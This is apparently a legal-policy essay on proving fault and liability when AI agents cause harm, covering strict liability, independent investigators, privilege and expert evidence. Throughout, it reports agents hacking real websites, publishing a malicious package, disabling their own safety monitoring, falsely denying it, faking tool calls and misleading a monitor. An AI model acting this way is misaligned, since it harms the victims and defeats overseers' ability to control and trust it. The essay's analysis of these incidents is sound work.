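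In the fifth study, researchers described the AI either as a single system or as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's causal rating was 51 with the single system and 25 with the two parts, although the user's conduct was the same. This is awkward for trials. In the bakery's case, the accounting firm's lawyers might describe the agent as a long list of separate components to make the firm seem less of a cause.

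Unlike mock jurors, though, the participants heard no lawyers, received no legal instructions and did not discuss the case. The stories also described exactly what had happened. Participants could give every party a high score, whereas a jury's percentages have to add up to 100. The studies do not show how jurors would divide the AI's share among companies and people, which is the most important question for a developer.

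### Would strict liability avoid the inquiry?

A court could skip much of this argument if developers had to pay for the harm their systems cause whether or not they were careless. American law already has this rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it is not in common use.

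In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an activity subject to strict liability. To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff usually has to identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken. Nobody yet knows which precautions would make a powerful model safe, so a developer could follow every accepted practice, harm outsiders anyway and owe nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for that harm, which would give it a reason to look for better precautions or delay a release.

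Strict liability removes some of the need to explain why a system caused harm, but a claimant must still show whose system it was. Under this rule, Hugging Face would not have to argue about the June alarm or the decision to resume testing. It would still have to prove that the agents were OpenAI's, which nobody outside the company could confirm for a week.

The Hugging Face intrusion may be a poor test case for Weil's proposal. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a company that had shipped a toxic chemical by rail. The chemical had leaked from a tank car, and Judge Richard Posner reasoned that ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. OpenAI's lawyers could make the same argument, since staff might have stopped the test in June. They could do so even while denying negligence,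 because defendants often plead conflicting defenses as alternatives. Weil's proposal fits better where a developer tested thoroughly, heeded every warning and still released a model that did serious damage.

The other conditions are also difficult to apply. Millions of people use AI agents, but very few companies train the most advanced models, so whether the activity counts as common depends on which one the court considers. The rule covers physical harm, including property damage, but Hugging Face's main losses may have been the cost of investigating and rebuilding its systems, which a court might treat as purely economic.

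Ramakrishnan considers the problem of proving breach, and treats misuse and behavioural malfunction separately, which is useful because they require different proof. A victim of misuse can compare the harmful requests with the safeguards and ask whether a competitor's model would have refused them, whereas a victim of a malfunction has to find a careless decision somewhere in training, testing or release. Even with complete access to Mythos 5, Anthropic found no definitive root cause in its training. The argument for strict liability is therefore stronger for malfunctions, where a careless developer is more likely to escape liability for lack of proof.

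### The argument that negligence suits produce information

Defenders of negligence rules can answer that the inquiry into fault is useful beyond the case at hand. The legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argued in 2022 that liability rules affect how much the public learns about defendants' behaviour. To decide whether a developer was careless, a court has to look at its tests, its warnings and the alternatives it rejected. Other developers can learn from the result, and regulators can turn it into standards. If a developer is liable regardless of fault, neither side has much reason to bring out that evidence. Losing it is a serious drawback in a field where nobody agrees on what reasonable care requires.

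The benefit depends on cases reaching a public judgment. Toyota settled within hours of the Oklahoma verdict, and courts often keep technical evidence confidential. A victim also has to afford the lawsuit before anyone learns anything from it. The bakery might well give up if it had to pay several experts to recover the cost of six years of ledgers.

A negligence rule can also discourage candour. OpenAI's published account of the June alarm would be very useful to a plaintiff trying to prove breach, and a company's lawyers might advise it to publish less next time. Under strict liability, the same account would damage the company's case much less, because carelessness would no longer decide the outcome, but admitting that the agents were its own would damage it more. A sensible strict liability rule would therefore need a separate duty to report incidents and keep records, so that a company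 could not avoid liability by staying anonymous.

### Where a strict rule still needs the labels

Several limits on strict liability make the cause of a harm matter again. One is that strict liability covers only harm from the kind of danger that justifies it. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed their young. Washington's Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because blasting is abnormally dangerous for its risk of flying debris or shock waves, not for its risk of frightening mink. If the law made AI developers strictly liable because models may act against instructions, a developer could similarly argue that harm from a broken lookup tool came from a different danger.

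Misuse raises the same difficulty, and courts disagree on how to treat it. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives store to hide their theft, and the Alaska Supreme Court held the owners strictly liable for the damage. English law has long been more lenient toward defendants. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody deliberately blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, which flooded a tenant's stock on a lower floor. The Privy Council held that the landlord was not liable for a stranger's malicious act.

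Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends even more on the labels. Some AI disasters would be too large for any company to pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot fully deter them. Weil would have courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. If a type of failure causes a loss of $1 million in 999 cases out of 1,000 and $100 billion in the other, and the developer could pay at most $10 billion, spreading the unpaid $90 billion over the smaller cases would add about $90 million to each. These estimates would involve guesswork, and the added damages would be 90 times the actual loss, while the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. The calculation also makes sense only if the small failure and the disaster have the same cause. A small failure may be a warning of something worse if the model knowingly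 went beyond its limits, but probably not if the cause was an outdated entry in a client database.

In the bakery's case, the wording of a strict liability rule could decide the result. The evidence left a 40 per cent chance of misalignment, 35 per cent of a faulty tool and 25 per cent of a grudge.

| Strict rule | What has to be more likely than not | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor pays for any harm its agent does | The agent deleted the records (certain) | The bakery wins |
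| The same, unless the bakery fails to rule out misuse | The cause was not misuse (75%) | The bakery wins |
| The same, unless the vendor proves misuse | The cause was misuse (25%) | The bakery wins |
| The developer pays only for behavioural malfunctions | The cause was misalignment (40%) | The bakery loses |

If new evidence raised the chance of a grudge to 60 per cent, the bakery would win only under the first rule. An exemption for misuse therefore gives the vendor a reason to investigate the employee, and perhaps to blame someone innocent. Exempting only misuse that the vendor could not reasonably have prevented would be fairer to the bakery but bring back much of the negligence inquiry.

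Another advantage of the first rule is that it leaves the question of cause to a party better able to investigate it. After paying the bakery, the vendor could try to recover the money from the developer, the tool supplier or the employee. That dispute would still depend on whether the cause was misalignment, an accident or misuse, but the vendor, unlike the bakery, has the transcript and can negotiate access to the model in its contract with the developer.

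## Who investigates, and what a court can use

A vendor that investigates its own agent stands to lose money if it finds misalignment, because other customers may then bring claims. A finding of user error would end the matter cheaply. The vendor can steer the investigation toward that finding without lying, since it chooses which transcripts to search, which experiments to run and when to stop.

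Companies sometimes publish findings that hurt them. Anthropic's September revision made its model look worse, and only the company could have made some of its other discoveries. During a month-long freeze that began in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its production training environments for faults such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training for longer. These findings would be strong evidence for a victim who alleged careless training.

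### What the companies missed

Anthropic began its search in July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three incidents, but the AI agent it used to find runs with internet access had missed a whole set of them. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR's upcoming outside review, and in that set they found a fourth incident, the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6.

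Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but four known incidents are a weak test, because a search that missed a quarter of all such incidents would still find all four about 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴). Claude also belongs to the same family as the models under investigation, and Mythos 5's reasoning had already led one of Anthropic's monitors to conclude that nothing was wrong. Anthropic could measure the miss rate by hiding invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many Claude finds.

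In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even if OpenAI's delay was innocent, a victim who hears about a breach after three months may find that its own logs have expired.

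In October OpenAI described two cases that it could not fully explain. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. A court order for more documents might not help much, since OpenAI already had the records. Admitting this is more useful than guessing confidently, but it does not help a plaintiff who has to prove the cause.

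### Outside investigators

Outside testers have found incidents too. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that Irregular, a testing company, uncovered a case in which OpenAI models got onto the internet by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as their fictional target. But Irregular was hardly neutral, because it had also built the exercise in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package.

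METR has no such stake, but its inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion shows how much the host company can shape an investigation. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could cover, and the agreed scope left out the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could redact anything not public. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report included more than 100. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

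The choice of transcripts also mattered. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to miss agents that saw the message board but did not take part in the attack. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board.

METR has more freedom under its agreement to investigate the four Claude incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. On 23 November, the list of updates on METR's website included no report on these incidents, though the list omits some of METR's work.

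A broader arrangement followed on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have "employee-like access" and would publish their own risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the six evaluators' conclusions. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Earlier terms were tighter. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's own account of misalignment to work from, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions.

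METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in public, on a different subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Members of the public can still choose to trust METR's judgment, but a court would have more trouble relying on it, because an expert witness in federal litigation normally has to disclose the facts behind an opinion so that the other side can attack it.

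Who pays an evaluator can also affect its independence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Even an evaluator the company doesn't pay depends on the company to invite it back.

### Regulators

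A regulator can investigate a company without being invited. In mid-October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the AI Act.

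None of this compensates a victim directly. The FTC generally has to keep documents it obtains by subpoena confidential, but a victim who sues can ask the company for the same documents. Published findings would help more, because a US federal court can admit the factual findings of a legally authorised government investigation in a civil case, unless there is reason to distrust them, even if the investigators never testify. The rule against hearsay has no such exception for the findings of a private body such as METR, so a plaintiff would probably have to call one of its investigators as a witness.

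### Should investigators stay out of the question of blame?

Under an international agreement, air-accident investigators work only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, Congress bars the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from damages suits, though courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. The family of someone who died in a crash can use the recorder data but has to find its own expert on the cause. The aircraft's manufacturer takes part in the inquiry because it knows the machine, but the NTSB leads it and bars the manufacturer from sending lawyers or insurers. English law is less strict about the use of accident reports in court. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a judge could consider an official report, including its opinions.

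Aviation investigators also look beyond the pilot. Ezell and colleagues describe a classification with four levels: the organisation's practices, its supervision, the conditions at the time and the unsafe act itself. An investigator who applied it to the Hugging Face intrusion would have to record both what the agents did and OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

The main argument for separating investigation from liability is that negligence suits can discourage candour. METR faced a milder form of this pressure when drafting its report. It worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and acknowledged that this affected some drafting decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. Developers would presumably worry more about damages than about an awkward report.

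But aviation's arrangement works because airlines must report crashes and investigators can take the wreckage. If AI developers got legal protection for voluntary reports, they could still choose which incidents to report. A better exchange would make reporting compulsory, give victims the raw records and keep only the investigators' opinions out of court. This would still be hard on the bakery, which can't easily afford an expert to replace those opinions.

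### Privilege and later fixes

When a company asks lawyers to run its internal inquiry, some of the results may be privileged, meaning the other side cannot obtain them. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected what employees told their company's lawyers during an internal investigation, but not the underlying facts. The vendor cannot make the Friday transcript privileged by sending it to a lawyer, though it may be able to protect the lawyer's memorandum discussing it.

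Reruns of the agent are harder to classify. American courts partly protect material that a party prepares because it expects litigation, but a judge can order the party to disclose factual work if the other side has a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. If the vendor has retired the model since it ran the tests, the bakery has a good argument for seeing the results. The protection may also fail if the company would have investigated anyway. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned it, because the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the House of Lords let a widow see an internal report on the collision that had killed her husband, because litigation was not the report's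 dominant purpose.

A company may also publish the experiments that help it and withhold the rest as privileged. If it then relies on the published ones in court, a judge may decide that fairness requires it to produce the others.

If the vendor adds a confirmation step on the Monday after the deletion, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits the use of that fix as evidence. The limit applies to defect claims as well as negligence claims, because otherwise a company might delay a repair to protect itself in court. But California's Supreme Court has let plaintiffs use later fixes as evidence in strict product liability claims since 1974.

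The timing of the injury matters too. In August Anthropic told its testing partners to check that every exercise was solvable and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the setting. Under Rule 407, a victim of the earlier package incident could not use this guidance to prove negligence. Someone injured in October could, because the guidance would have come before the injury. Many federal courts also hold that the rule covers the repair but not the investigation that led to it, so the rule probably would not exclude Anthropic's September findings about its model.

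### Three kinds of evidence under the Daubert test

Before a federal jury hears an expert, the judge has to decide whether the expert's method is reliable. In the leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. The list is flexible. Some states, including New York, look mainly at acceptance in the field.

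| Evidence | Testability | Error rate | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | High, if other systems kept separate records | An expert can estimate gaps and false entries | Strong for ordinary records |
| Resampling | High, if the other side can run the same model | Known for each measured rate, but not for the explanation | Growing |
| Interpretability | Partial | Unknown for claims about a model's beliefs | Weak for such claims |

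A log usually gets into evidence without passing this test, because a qualified person can certify that the system produces accurate records, but an expert's conclusions from the log do have to pass it. METR's work at OpenAI is a useful model. METR took 100 random messages from the agents' message board, looked for the action that had produced each one, and estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity there. It also found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked. The fakes it found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out more convincing ones. A judge would probably admit evidence with limits like these and let the lawyers argue about the gaps.

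AI summaries are less reliable. METR had to delegate much of its reading to AI agents, and one of them described a malicious code submission without making clear that it was deceptive. Another invented differences between two datasets. An expert who relies on such summaries should be ready to say how many of them a person checked.

Resampling is easy to test, since another expert can repeat the runs. Part of its error rate is also easy to calculate. If the office agent deletes the records in 60 of 100 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 50 to 69 per cent. That interval only shows how precisely the expert measured the rate, and the judge also needs to know how often the method leads experts to the wrong cause. Researchers could find out by building agents with known faults, some in the model and some in the tools, and asking experts who don't know the answers to diagnose them.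 Without such a study, an expert can safely testify that this model often deletes records under these conditions. A claim that a particular fact caused Friday's deletion is easier to challenge, although both Anthropic and AISI have used the method in serious investigations.

Interpretability evidence is the hardest to get admitted. A probe trained on labelled examples has a measurable error rate, but only for examples of that kind. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. The gap between data on hints in multiple-choice questions and a conclusion about an office agent's approval rule looks wide. The tool that turns activations into English has no known error rate for what a model believes, so a judge should probably exclude its output as proof of belief, though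 the expert can still use it to find leads.

A proposed federal rule would close a gap in this system. Draft Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, covers machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. Such evidence would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet it. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments. The rule would apply if the vendor submitted an AI's written analysis of the transcript and called nobody to defend it. It probably would not apply to a storage log that only recorded the delete command. The comment period closed in February 2026, and the rule is not in force. It could not take effect before December 2027 because the Supreme Court and Congress also have a role in approving federal rules.

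### Repeating the other side's experiment

If the vendor's expert reruns the agent and blames the employee, the bakery's expert will want to repeat the study. In addition to the transcript, the expert needs the settings and tool records that Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep, the same model version, the software around it and each altered version of the transcript. If another model simulated the outside world or graded the results, the expert also needs that model and its instructions. The vendor should hand over every output, including those from experiments it abandoned.

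When METR investigates a serious incident, it also wants to interview staff, search the training data and, ideally, see what happens when developers remove parts of that data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The bakery could not justify all of this for the loss of its ledgers, but it could reasonably ask for access to the model itself. Federal discovery rules let a party test or sample electronic material as well as read it. Courts already have experience with confidential software, as when Barr and the other engineers examined Toyota's code.

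An ordinary customer account might not be a fair substitute. OpenAI's filters against hacking interfered with METR's work until the company gave it a version without them. OpenAI also raised METR's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The bakery's expert would need far less capacity, but would need a way to keep the experiments private. If the experiments run on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read every question the expert tries, so the court should restrict who can see the logs.

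The model may also be out of service. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that most of the agents had used, and restricted researchers' access to it. This is sensible security, and encryption preserves the weights, but an outside expert could not repeat the attack on that model unless OpenAI restored access. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Even with the weights, an expert needs software that can run them and tools that behave as they did at the time.

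The bakery's first letter should therefore ask the vendor to preserve the model and its surrounding software as well as the transcript. If the model is gone, the expert can regrade the saved outputs and check the arithmetic, but cannot test a change that the vendor's expert didn't try. If the vendor retired the model after running its own tests, the judge would have good reason to give those tests little weight or to keep them from the jury.
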